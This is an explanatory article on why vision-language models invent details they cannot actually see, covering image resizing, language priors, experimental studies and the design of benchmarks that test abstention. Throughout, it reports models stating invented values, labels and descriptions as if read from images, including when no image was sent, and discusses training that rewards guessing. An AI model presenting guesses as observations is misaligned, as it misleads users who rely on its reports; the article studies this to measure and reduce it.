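# When vision-language models invent what they cannot see in an image

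## What happens when a model is asked about something it cannot make out

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, transcribe documents and answer questions about charts, forms and screenshots. When a question is about a detail too small or blurred for the model to make out, the model often answers anyway, with a word or number that looks as if it was read from the image.

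Suppose a user uploads a photo of a receipt that is 2,250 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, with the total printed in digits 24 pixels high. A person can read those digits easily. Before GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1 processes the photo, however, the service shrinks it by default. OpenAI's published rule limits the image to a 2,048-pixel square, then limits its shorter side to 768 pixels. The model therefore receives an image of 768 by 1,024 pixels, in which the digits are about 8 pixels high. If the user asks for the total, the model may still give an amount to the cent, such as $47.85, in the same tone it uses to give the name of the shop.

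Whether 8 pixels is too few depends on the picture. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) studied text that volunteers had filmed while walking backwards away from it. Models began to read less accurately when text was about 20 pixels tall in this footage, compared with about 5 pixels for clean digital text. Each model had a single pass, without zooming or lengthy reasoning, so the thresholds apply to a quick look. An 8-pixel digit may therefore be legible in a clean screenshot but probably not on a creased receipt under kitchen light.

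### From the file to the answer

Services first resize the image, and their rules differ a good deal. The table shows what happens to the receipt under two model makers' published rules, with digit heights calculated from those rules.

| Model and setting | Image the model receives (pixels) | Height of the 24-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, default | 768 × 1,024 | 8 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | about 950 × 1,270 | 10 |
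| GPT-6 Astra, "high" setting | about 1,370 × 1,830 | 15 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | about 1,660 × 2,210 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,250 × 3,000 | 24 |

So how hard the receipt is to read depends on the model. The shrinking is also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, warns that shrinking can make text less legible, but the service does it automatically unless the sender asks for an error message instead. Even a modest scan can be shrunk. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are below the older models' limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page exceeds a second limit on total area, so it is reduced to 924 by 1,307.

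The system then cuts the image into small squares called patches, 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's newer models. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the patches into vectors. A projector then converts those into visual tokens, which are the kind of vector the language model uses for words. Tang and Shin write the visual tokens as K = P(E(patchify(I))), where E is the encoder, P is the projector, and I is the resized image rather than the user's original file.

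Finally, the language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the visual tokens, the question and what it has written so far. After "The total is $", digits are by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the visual tokens show which digits are correct. If they don't, the model can still produce digits from its language prior, the patterns it has learned for what receipts usually contain.

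Detail can be lost at each of these stages. The cleanest evidence on resizing comes from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026). Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes, which models can't guess from expectations about language, on plain gray backgrounds of four sizes. They then found the smallest text that each of seven models read correctly half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest background and 12.0 pixels tall on the largest, which the service shrinks most. The older Claude limits leave 1.74 times fewer pixels per side than the newer ones, and on the largest background the readable size rose by almost exactly that factor, 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next-largest background, the match was looser, at about 1.55 for both.

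Some of the loss must occur after resizing. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the readable size grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across backgrounds that its host does not shrink. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) pointed to the encoder. The widely used CLIP type learns by matching pictures to captions, which favors the salient objects in a scene over its fine detail. The projector loses information as well. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared image vectors before and after projection and found that the rankings of their nearest neighbors diverged by 40 to 60 percent. It also found that losses in individual patches helped explain wrong answers about fine detail.

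Even when detail survives this far, the model may not use it in its answer. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave models sharp drawings of simple shapes and asked questions such as whether two circles overlap. They also trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a network's internal activations contain, on the encoder output of two small open models. On two of the tasks, the probes were at least 99.47 percent accurate both before and after the projector, so the language model received the information but failed to use it. These models are old now, but a newer one shows a similar gap with text. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 49 percent of the relevant text when characters were 9 pixels high and 86 percent when they were 15. At 15 pixels, it answered only 64 percent of questions about that text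 from the image, and 81 percent at 24 pixels.

The detail left after resizing and encoding is the effective resolution of the image, which may be much lower than that of the user's file. By default, no step reports the difference to the language model. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not process image metadata, so a receipt that the service shrank to 768 by 1,024 pixels looks to the model just like one photographed at that size. Some information about the lost detail may still reach the language model. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) describes a probe that could read how blurred a photo was from the hidden states of three models. However, the photos showed objects, not shrunken text, and information that a probe can find does not necessarily affect what the model writes.

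### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation here means giving a specific answer as if it had been seen, when the image the model received does not support it. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) give a typical case. They blurred the label "Academic Funding" in a chart from a scientific paper and asked GPT-5.2 about the blurred region. It answered "Customer Support", a category that is not in the chart, and did not mention the blur.

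Models do not always invent an answer. Vohra and Xu found that when codes were far too small to read, models rarely claimed to have read them. However, their prompt required each model to say whether the code was readable, which makes it easy to admit that it was not. An ordinary user asking for a total does not also ask whether the image is readable.

The usual umbrella term for invented content is hallucination, which Liu and colleagues define as a contradiction between the text and the image, with the image taken as fact. Their examples include a description that mentions a laptop and a small dog when the picture contains neither. That picture is clear enough to show that the description is wrong. The receipt fits the definition badly because an answer can't contradict a digit that is illegible, although their survey does list unclear images among the causes of hallucination.

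Misreading is a different fault, in which the image is clear but the model still reads it wrongly, as when it takes a crisp 8 for a 3. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues saw this in the models they tested, four of which averaged 58 percent accuracy on sharp drawings. Telling the models to decline when an image is poor would not have helped, because the drawings were clear.

Some questions assume something false. Oamen and colleagues, for example, asked how certain results compared with a benchmark line in a chart that has no such line. Because the chart is legible, a good answer corrects the user instead of complaining about image quality. Handling such questions well is a separate ability from admitting that something is illegible. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 out of 1 for resisting references to nonexistent chart elements, but when asked directly about labels that the researchers had blurred beyond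 recovery, it acknowledged the problem only 8 percent of the time.

A model may describe an image when none was provided, an extreme relative of confabulation that *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls mirage behavior. Conversely, a model may withhold an answer it could give. According to Anthropic, Claude refuses as a matter of policy to name people in images, even when the face is clear. Such a refusal can look much like "I can't make this out", but it doesn't indicate whether the image was legible.

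If a model guesses a total of $47.85 from an unreadable smudge, that is confabulation even if the receipt really did come to $47.85, because the image did not support the figure. The same habit will produce a wrong total on the next receipt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions about images, with the images removed. For 46 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. That count is generous, since only one of the five models had to be right and some of the questions were multiple choice, but it does show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model saw what it was asked about.

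A hedged guess is harder to classify. "The total is blurred; it might be $47.85" is not confabulation, because the model presents the figure as a guess. A general remark about image quality followed by a flat "Total: $47.85" is confabulation, because the reader cannot tell that the remark applies to that number. If software copies only the number into a spreadsheet, even a careful hedge is lost.

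A word inferred from its surroundings is different because the image indirectly supports it. If a chart's axis runs 10, 20, a blur, 40, then the blurred number is 30. Tang and Shin count this kind of inference among the strengths of VLMs and mention that "Nutrition Facts" is almost always followed by "Calories". The heading does not indicate the number of calories, however. On the receipt, a model could infer the word "TOTAL" from its position, and it might recover the amount by adding up legible prices if it knows about any tax or discount. It could not infer the exact amount from what a grocery bill typically comes to.

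### Three states of legibility

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from degraded receipts, invoices and identity cards, and sorts individual characters by how well a person can recognize them. The same sorting works for words, numbers and larger details.

- **Clear.** The detail is plainly visible, and the model should report it without fuss.
- **Degraded but recoverable.** Part of the detail is missing or blurred, but what remains, together with its context, leaves one reasonable reading. The model should give that reading and mark it as uncertain or inferred.
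- **Unrecoverable.** Several readings fit equally well, or nothing is left to read. The model should say so and supply no specific value, while still reporting whatever else it can read.

Researchers disagree about how much hidden text a model should recover. In an example from He and colleagues, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" completely hidden. Their scheme keeps the "e", flags it as anomalous, and leaves a gap for "ti", although any English reader could complete the word. Oamen and colleagues want the model to fill in missing letters when context makes them clear, and they count abstaining in such a case as a failure. The two approaches suit different jobs. A transcription is a record of what is on the page, and if a model silently fills in letters, nobody can tell them from the letters it saw. Someone who asks what a sign says is better served by "Beautiful,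 with two letters covered" than by a gap.

When a detail is unrecoverable, a question about it is unanswerable because the image does not determine the answer. A question is also unanswerable if the information was never in the picture, such as a request for the statistical significance of a difference that a chart merely plots. The right response is abstention, which means withholding an answer and saying that the evidence is insufficient. Abstaining on a question that can be answered from the image is false abstention. A model that called every receipt illegible would be useless, even though it would never confabulate.

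A model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Stated confidence is what the model gives, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words or digits it wrote, which a system can sometimes read out directly. With either measure, it matters what the model is confident about. Vohra and Xu found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were confident 98 percent of the time when asked about codes too small to read. In every one of those replies, the model had said that the code was unreadable and was confident in that verdict, so the result did not show the overconfidence it first seemed to.

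### Legibility depends on the question as well as the image

Many questions about a degraded image can still be answered. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) shows this with human readers, using images that contain one text in fine contours and another in coarse shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read 99.7 percent of the contour texts. At 64 by 64, they could read none of the contour texts but 98.7 percent of the shaded ones. Only ten people took part, but the small sample is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

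Models show a similar split. When *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reduced document images to a quarter of their size, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell to chance at recognizing font size but still recognized font color more than 97 percent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, when an image of a handwritten insurance form shrinks, small email and phone fields tend to become unreadable before the larger names. Models can also answer many questions correctly when part of a picture is covered. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 94 percent of 300 questions correctly with normal images, 88 and 78 percent at two levels of blacking out, and 50 percent with no image. A model that declined every question about a damaged image would therefore withhold many correct answers.

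The reverse case is harder for a user to notice because the file looks fine. Vohra and Xu describe a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels in which a car is 20 pixels wide. The car reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide, and its color may be lost even though anyone who zooms in on the original can see it. Similarly, when the receipt is 768 by 1,024 pixels, the shop's name in large type may be clear while the total is not. If the user crops a 700-pixel square around the total and sends that instead, OpenAI's older rule doesn't shrink it, and the digits arrive at their full 24 pixels.

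## Why the model writes something plausible instead of stopping

When a model reads $47.85 from a smudge, it settles on one amount even though the image doesn't favor it, and it gives that amount instead of saying that the digits are illegible. Experiments explain fairly well why it settles on a particular amount. The usual explanation for why it answers at all is that training rewards answers over admissions of ignorance, which is plausible but much less tested.

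### What decides when the pixels can't

Bayes' rule describes how a reader should combine the marks on a page with expectations about what the page contains. For a candidate text T and an image I, the rule is:

P(T | I) ∝ P(I | T) × P(T)

P(T | I) is the probability of the text T given the image I. P(I | T) is how likely these pixels would be if the page really contained T. P(T) is how likely T is before the reader looks at the doubtful pixels, given the language, the type of document and the legible words nearby. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The reader multiplies P(I | T) by P(T) for every candidate text, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

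If several readings fit the pixels equally well, P(I | T) is the same for all of them, so their ranking depends only on P(T), how probable each reading is without the image.

Suppose a smudge completely hides one letter of "rec_ipt". "Receipt" is the only ordinary English word that fits, so a reader who fills in an "e" will almost always be right. If the smudge instead hides two digits of a random serial number, there are 100 equally likely pairs, so any guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

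When a model fills the gaps in both the word and the serial number, the results look equally certain. Their probabilities may differ greatly, but the answer doesn't show those probabilities. The receipt total is more like the serial number than the word, since many amounts are about equally likely.

Expectation can also beat weak evidence that points the other way. Dividing the rule for reading A by the rule for reading B gives the odds between them:

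P(A | I) / P(B | I) = [P(I | A) / P(I | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a sign says "MMOTEL", and a blurry photo of it fits "MMOTEL" 20 times better than "MOTEL" (all figures here are invented). If "MOTEL" is 10,000 times more likely before anyone looks at the photo, the odds still favor "MOTEL" by 500 to 1. If a sharp photo fit "MMOTEL" a million times better, the odds would favor "MMOTEL" by 100 to 1. An ideal reader would therefore misread the blurry photo but not the sharp one.

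A VLM learns to predict the next token from the image and the preceding text. This training pushes it to behave much as if it were applying Bayes' rule, although it isn't programmed to and training doesn't guarantee it. The rule is useful here because it makes predictions that researchers can check. Nonsense should be harder for the model to read than equally legible prose, especially when visual detail is scarce. When the image is sharp, the model should read what is there, even if it is unexpected.

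### Reading pages of nonsense

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR on nonsense text to find out how much of its performance came from the image and how much from its language model. DeepSeek-OCR encodes a page of text as a small number of visual tokens, then uses the language model to write the text back out. DeepSeek claimed 97 percent precision when a page had fewer than 10 text tokens for each visual token, and about 60 percent at 20 to 1.

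The test used 112 English pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens, rendered as clean images. A second version replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and a third swapped two letters in a tenth of the words. The last version contained only "words" made of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed case, with no vocabulary or grammar to rely on. The table gives the precision, in percent, for three modes of DeepSeek-OCR. Tiny compresses the page most and Base least.

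| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10 percent of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

Tiny lost 11 points on the absurd words and Base lost less than one, so expectation mattered most where there was the least visual detail, as Bayes' rule predicts. Random letters hurt every mode badly, although the fall to about 20 percent reported in the paper's abstract applies only to Tiny. Many of the errors were ordinary English words. For example, DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already", "eepetadr" as "expected" and "Squeaker" as "Square".

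The random letters were legible. One of the 11 other systems compared, PaddleOCR-v5, is a traditional system that recognizes characters separately from any language modeling. It scored 94 percent on the ordinary text and 90 percent on the random letters. Most of the systems that write text directly from the image fell much further. Qwen2.5-VL 72B went from 99 to 57 percent and HunyuanOCR from 98 to 38, though the larger MonkeyOCR model still scored 80. Liang and colleagues conclude that traditional systems are more robust, but only PaddleOCR's results support this. The other traditional system, MinerU, scored below 10 percent on both kinds of text because it treated the whole page as a single box.

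They also overstate their result when they conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from hallucination rather than recognition. A language model can correctly read a half-legible word by combining the image with what it expects the word to be, so Tiny's 68-point drop does not measure how much of the ordinary text it guessed. Random mixed-case strings are also harder for other reasons. For instance, a capital "W" and a small "w" look much alike without a familiar word around them. Still, the experiment shows that a high score on prose is a poor predictor of how well a system will read a serial number.

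In another test, Liang and colleagues rendered increasingly long story passages as images. With 2,500 text tokens, Base mode produced an almost perfect transcript, except that "Xingfu Road" became "Yingxiu Road". With 3,000, the transcript contained the sentence "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine", which was not in the story. With 3,500, it repeated phrases in a loop, and by 8,500 it consisted only of stray HTML tags. Before its output visibly broke down, the model wrote fluent text that was wrong, and someone who had only the first transcript would have no reason to doubt the name of the road.

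### Clear letters can lose to a common word

The "MMOTEL" sign is a real example from *When Semantics Mislead Vision*. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photos so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa", and the models they tested still gave the original words. This is misreading rather than confabulation, because the edited text was still legible. An ideal reader with a clear image would have reported the altered spelling. Either the visual evidence was already weak when it reached the language model, or the language model gave it too little weight.

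A language model processes its input in a series of layers. To see where the errors arose, researchers calculated which token the model would favor if it stopped at each layer. For each wrong answer, they compared the probability of the first incorrect token, P_hal, with that of the correct token, P_gt. The score P_hal / (P_hal + P_gt) is high at layers that favor the error. Some intermediate layers were more likely to favor the correct token, which suggests that information about the true spelling had reached the language model in at least some cases.

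In Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey, the layers that attended more to the area of the image containing the text also tended to have lower error scores on three sets of questions. Liu, Shu and colleagues suggest that this attention prevents the errors, but the result is only a correlation. A second result gives their explanation some support. When they blended the activations of the most text-focused layer into the final one, accuracy rose by about 4 percent on their benchmark of 1,730 images, which includes many incomplete words and isolated numbers. However, blending may alter more than the effect of attention.

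Expectation can override visual evidence in ordinary scenes as well. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to complete captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In that photo, the women are playing soccer, but a model may write "volleyball", which men are playing elsewhere in the picture. To measure expectation, they removed the image and compared the probability of the word the model then chose with that of the correct word:

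p_ling = P(chosen word) / [P(chosen word) + P(correct word)]

Across 2,839 captions, higher scores went with more wrong completions in all five models. This link was weaker but still present when a model had correctly answered separate yes-or-no questions about what the photo showed. In those cases, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the score was at least 0.99. Some groups were small, and one had only 43 captions.

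Fang and colleagues then reworded captions to weaken the expectation without changing the visual information, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This could change the completion even though the model's answers about the photo stayed correct. They built these caption pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs do not show how common the cases are. They also do not claim that expectation is the only cause.

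Expectation also lets a model read "rec_ipt" as "receipt", so suppressing it altogether would do harm. Some of a model's useful knowledge about images comes from text alone. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models, each on text from a single type of source, then used the same method to teach them all to use images. The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations had been trained on text about reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food.

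### Damaged and missing pictures

Expectations can also come from the rest of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 99 percent of the time when the object was visible and 94 percent when exactly its pixels were blacked out. The black shape still showed the object's outline, which is evidence that the object was there. A black rectangle that also hid the immediate surroundings reduced the figure to 84 percent. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 percent of cases.

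The final answers did not show some of the effect of removing the object. The researchers also calculated Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when a model favors "yes". Removing the object reduced Δ but often left it above zero, so the model became less sure but still answered "yes". Answers were similarly stable when the researchers deleted visual tokens at random. Deleting 75 percent of them reduced accuracy by only about 3 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA. That result is weaker than it looks, because the vision encoder may already have spread information from the deleted tokens to the others.

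Adding "unknown" as a possible answer helped only in some conditions. When noise replaced most of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81 percent of images and Gemma 3 12B for 78 percent. When three quarters of the image was black, they chose it for 5 and 9 percent, and with no image at all, they never chose it. The two models may have learned to associate "unknown" with visible noise rather than with insufficient evidence.

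When there is no image, no visual evidence counters the model's expectations. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any pictures. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 percent.

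As with the serial number, the models didn't need specific evidence to invent very specific answers. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it produced a reminder to check the expiration date on the milk, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an apology addressed to "T.P."

The answers a model invents don't always reflect what is most common in the world. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, falsely stating in the prompt that an image was attached. The model's answers named diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than normal findings. A likely reason is that medical images discussed in writing show disease more often than those from routine checks, though the study didn't test this.

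Mirages were less common in consumer chat apps than when the researchers queried the models directly through their APIs. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a question removed most of that difference. A failed upload in automated software could therefore go unnoticed, especially if the software adds such a line itself.

Models also answer many questions correctly when the image is missing. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with images. Some of this accuracy comes from guessing, since the prompts required an answer. On a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 answered 44 percent correctly without images and 61.5 percent with them, while random guessing would get about 20 percent. It may have beaten chance without images by working out some answers from the text or having seen them in training.

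GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models have two modes, one for guessing and one for behaving as if an image were present. But the guessing prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, so the two prompts differed in more than one way.

OpenAI reports a much better result for GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. The average in *Mirage*, whose models included GPT-5, was more than 60 percent, but the two results do not necessarily conflict because the questions, settings and scoring all differed.

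Even if the lower figure is accurate, a missing chart is easier to detect than unreadable labels. A missing chart produces no visual tokens, while a blurred one produces as many as a sharp chart of the same size. This is consistent with the test by Oamen and colleagues, in which the later GPT-5.2 rarely acknowledged blurred labels.

Something similar to a mirage may happen even when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* compared the answers that two open models gave with and without the image. If a model's two answers agreed and used similar wording, the researchers labeled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labeled its answer with the image "normal". They then trained probes on internal activations recorded with the image present.

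Simple probes told the two kinds apart with 72 to 75 percent accuracy on radiology questions, compared with about 60 percent for a classifier that used only the answers' wording. The researchers found no such signal in the vision encoder or projector, which suggests that the difference arises in the language model. More elaborate probes reached 96 percent or more, but they compared activations with and without the image, much as the labels were made by comparing answers with and without it.

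The labels are also rough, because a model might use the image properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. *Mirage Probes* proposes two mechanisms. The model may answer from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

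### Why a guess can pay better than an admission

The most common explanation for why a model guesses at a smudge when it could write "illegible" is the way people train and score models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even the 1-in-100 guess at the serial number scores higher on average than abstaining.

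A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the penalty is c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. It would still complete "receipt" but would not guess the serial number.

The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much of real models' behavior it explains. Three sources offer hypotheses about the cause. OpenAI says that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident about uncertain answers because training rewards this. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to answer questions about images correctly may learn to ignore the image whenever its existing knowledge offers an easier way to the answer. *Mirage Probes* makes a similar suggestion about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces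 answers and training strengthens those that score well.

One experiment shows that such shortcuts exist. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading VLMs and scored on average over 10 percent higher than radiologists. A VLM trained on such questions could therefore get many of its rewards without learning to use the image. The experiment doesn't show that commercial models learned this way.

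Resizing images could also teach models to guess, even when the training data is accurate. If a person reads $47.85 from a full-size receipt and the training software then shrinks the photo until the digits are illegible, the model learns to produce an exact amount from an image that doesn't show one. None of these studies tested this.

The difference between o3 and GPT-5 in OpenAI's test suggests that training can greatly reduce invented answers, at least when the image is missing. But the two models differ in many ways, and the comparison does not show which of these differences reduced the invented answers. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often each invents details in illegible images. Asadi and colleagues list controlled training experiments among the work still to be done.

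## Building a test of whether a model admits it cannot see

Comparing those two models would require a test that detects when a model admits it cannot see something, without rewarding it for declining every question. To build one, a tester chooses a question, confirms that the image lacks the answer, and pairs it with a similar question whose answer is visible in an image. The tester then removes any cues that reveal which question is answerable, and scores the answerable and unanswerable questions together. Several benchmarks do some of this well, but most of them cover kinds of missing evidence other than illegible detail.

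### Choosing the question

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) sorts unanswerable questions about images into 13 categories, illustrated mostly with a photo of a picnic. Some questions are about details too fine to make out, such as whether a woman is wearing lipstick. Others are about things that are hidden or outside the frame, or that would hardly show in any photo, such as whether she has perfect pitch.

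These categories call for different replies. If nobody could answer the question from the photo, a model should say so. If the photo itself is poor, Davis wants the model to say there is a problem with it. A benchmark that combines all 13 categories in one score can make a model look good at admitting what it cannot see when it is only good at spotting false premises, as in a question about a horse that isn't there.

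The question in a legibility test should be about a detail that a model could read in a sharp enough image but could not guess. The total on a receipt works well if the tester picks the amount at random. Yes-or-no questions work badly, because a model that can't read even the legible images will still get about half of them right.

If a test is meant to measure whether a model abstains spontaneously, the prompt must also not mention that the model may decline. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) first tested models this way in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. They then repeated the test with an extra option such as "None of the above", and again with an explicit instruction to choose that option when nothing else fit. The second and third versions measure whether a model can recognize a problem when prompted to look for one, which is a different ability.

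### Real photos, edited items and natural gaps

The most realistic test questions come from people who needed the answers. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses questions that blind people asked aloud about photos they took with an app. They couldn't check whether a photo was sharp or showed the right thing. The questions that can't be answered from the photos include requests for an expiration date, an oven setting and a type of soup.

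Ten crowd workers answered each of the 31,173 questions in the dataset. They could write "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. The researchers counted a question as unanswerable when at least half of its ten answers were one or the other, which gave 28.63 percent. These questions therefore include both illegible photos and sharp ones that show the wrong thing, and up to five workers answered some of them. The dataset also lacks some of the worst photos, because experts removed 578 low-quality images that someone might have been able to enhance to reveal personal information.

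VizWiz shows real failures, but it has no sharp copy of each bad photo for comparison. Editing existing examples gives the tester more control. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) started with ordinary questions about photos and changed either the question or the photo. They changed the question by replacing a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel", or by negating it. They changed the photo by swapping it for a similar one, blacking out the relevant object, or covering that object with another part of the picture.

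These edits often left the question answerable, so at least three crowd workers judged each of the roughly 10,000 items, and the majority decided. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) counts 807 UNK-VQA questions whose key object had been blacked out, 311 of which the workers had judged still answerable. A tester who assumed that all 807 were unanswerable would have mislabeled more than a third of them.

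To build their benchmark, MM-UPD, Miyai and colleagues removed the correct option from 820 multiple-choice questions, gave 919 others the options from a different question, and paired 356 with the wrong image. None of these changes makes an image harder to read, so MM-UPD tests whether a model notices a mismatch.

*TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,354 questions about screenshots of code, photos, geometry diagrams and tables, and 1,151 of the questions are unanswerable. The photo questions come closest to testing legibility. One asks whether a cabinet contains any novels, but the titles of the books in it are too unclear to read. For the tables, the researchers blanked out cells that the answer depended on. For the geometry problems, they deleted a condition from the question, so these problems test reasoning more than sight.

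He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, dates from September 2026 and uses unedited photos in which the evidence is naturally missing. They built it in stages:

1. A large model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote questions about the photos, with a label and an explanation for each. After a first quality filter, 30,386 remained.
2. He and Chen trained a probe to predict from a question's wording alone whether it was answerable. They kept the 8,357 questions that the probe found hardest, including 4,066 with the label "unanswerable".
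3. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked those 4,066 against the photos and passed 926.
4. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852.

Each unanswerable question has one or more of six causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Why the photo can't answer the question | Share of the 926 |
|---|---|
| Too small or low in resolution | 52.38% |
| Hidden or not visible | 44.28% |
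| Outside the frame | 11.45% |
| Unreadable or indistinct text | 11.12% |
| Not present in the scene | 9.50% |
| Needs outside knowledge | 1.73% |

This makes VAD-R the most relevant of the five datasets to cases where a model can't make out a detail, although only 258 of its 1,852 questions are about text or symbols. The largest group, 814 questions, is about counting objects. The 300-question test set has only 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols, so a single reply changes abstention recall on them by almost five percentage points.

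One person checked a sample of 100 test questions and found 93 of the labels correct, six wrong and one borderline. The sample is small, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. He and Chen don't say how many of the errors were in unanswerable questions. Errors there would be especially harmful, because a model that correctly read a detail labeled illegible would lose credit.

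The second model rejected more than three quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions, so either many of the first model's labels were wrong or the check was very strict. He and Chen don't describe a similar check of the answerable questions, apart from those in the sample of 100. Using VLMs to decide what is too small to see is also somewhat circular, since the benchmark is meant to test that ability.

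### Legible to whom?

TUBench counts a photo question as unanswerable if the average person couldn't answer it just by looking at the image. This definition is sensible, but it assumes that people and models can read the same things and are looking at the same image, and neither assumption always holds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, created text that people can read but models mostly can't. They split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed one half in red and the other in green, one on top of the other. They also cut up the characters in 100 Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together. They report that ten human participants scored 100 percent on both tasks. The best model on the English words was GPT-5, at about 20 percent, and the best on the idioms was Claude Opus 4.1, at 5.2 percent. The difference is very large, though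 ten people is a small group and newer models may do better.

If a model says that it can't read one of these words, a test based on human legibility records a false abstention, even though the model is right that it can't. Davis would use "I can't judge" when someone else might be able to answer, and say that it isn't possible to tell only when nobody could. So "I can't read this" is a good reply for the red and green words, but "this is illegible" is false because people can read them.

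Shrinking an image can also make its label wrong. A tester who opens the full-size receipt on a large screen will label its total readable, even if the model receives the digits at a third of their height. If the digits are illegible at that size and the model declines to read them, the test will penalize a correct reply. Models resize images by different rules, so the right label depends on the model.

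The tester should therefore check legibility on the resized image. If a service publishes its resizing rule, the tester can apply it and save the result. It is simpler to use images so small that no service shrinks them. For example, a 700-pixel square is within the published limits for the OpenAI and Claude models discussed so far, so they would all receive the same pixels.

Several people should then type what they read in the resized image, without seeing the original or the correct answer. They can enlarge it as much as they like, since this adds no detail. Asking them to type the text is better than asking whether it is legible, because the tester can compare their answers with the actual text. A second group should guess the answer without the image, to show how much people can infer from context alone.

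A detail is readable if nearly everyone in the first group reads it correctly, and unreadable if they do no better than the people who never saw it. Details in between belong in a separate category, because a single right-or-wrong label would hide the difference between a careful inference and an invention.

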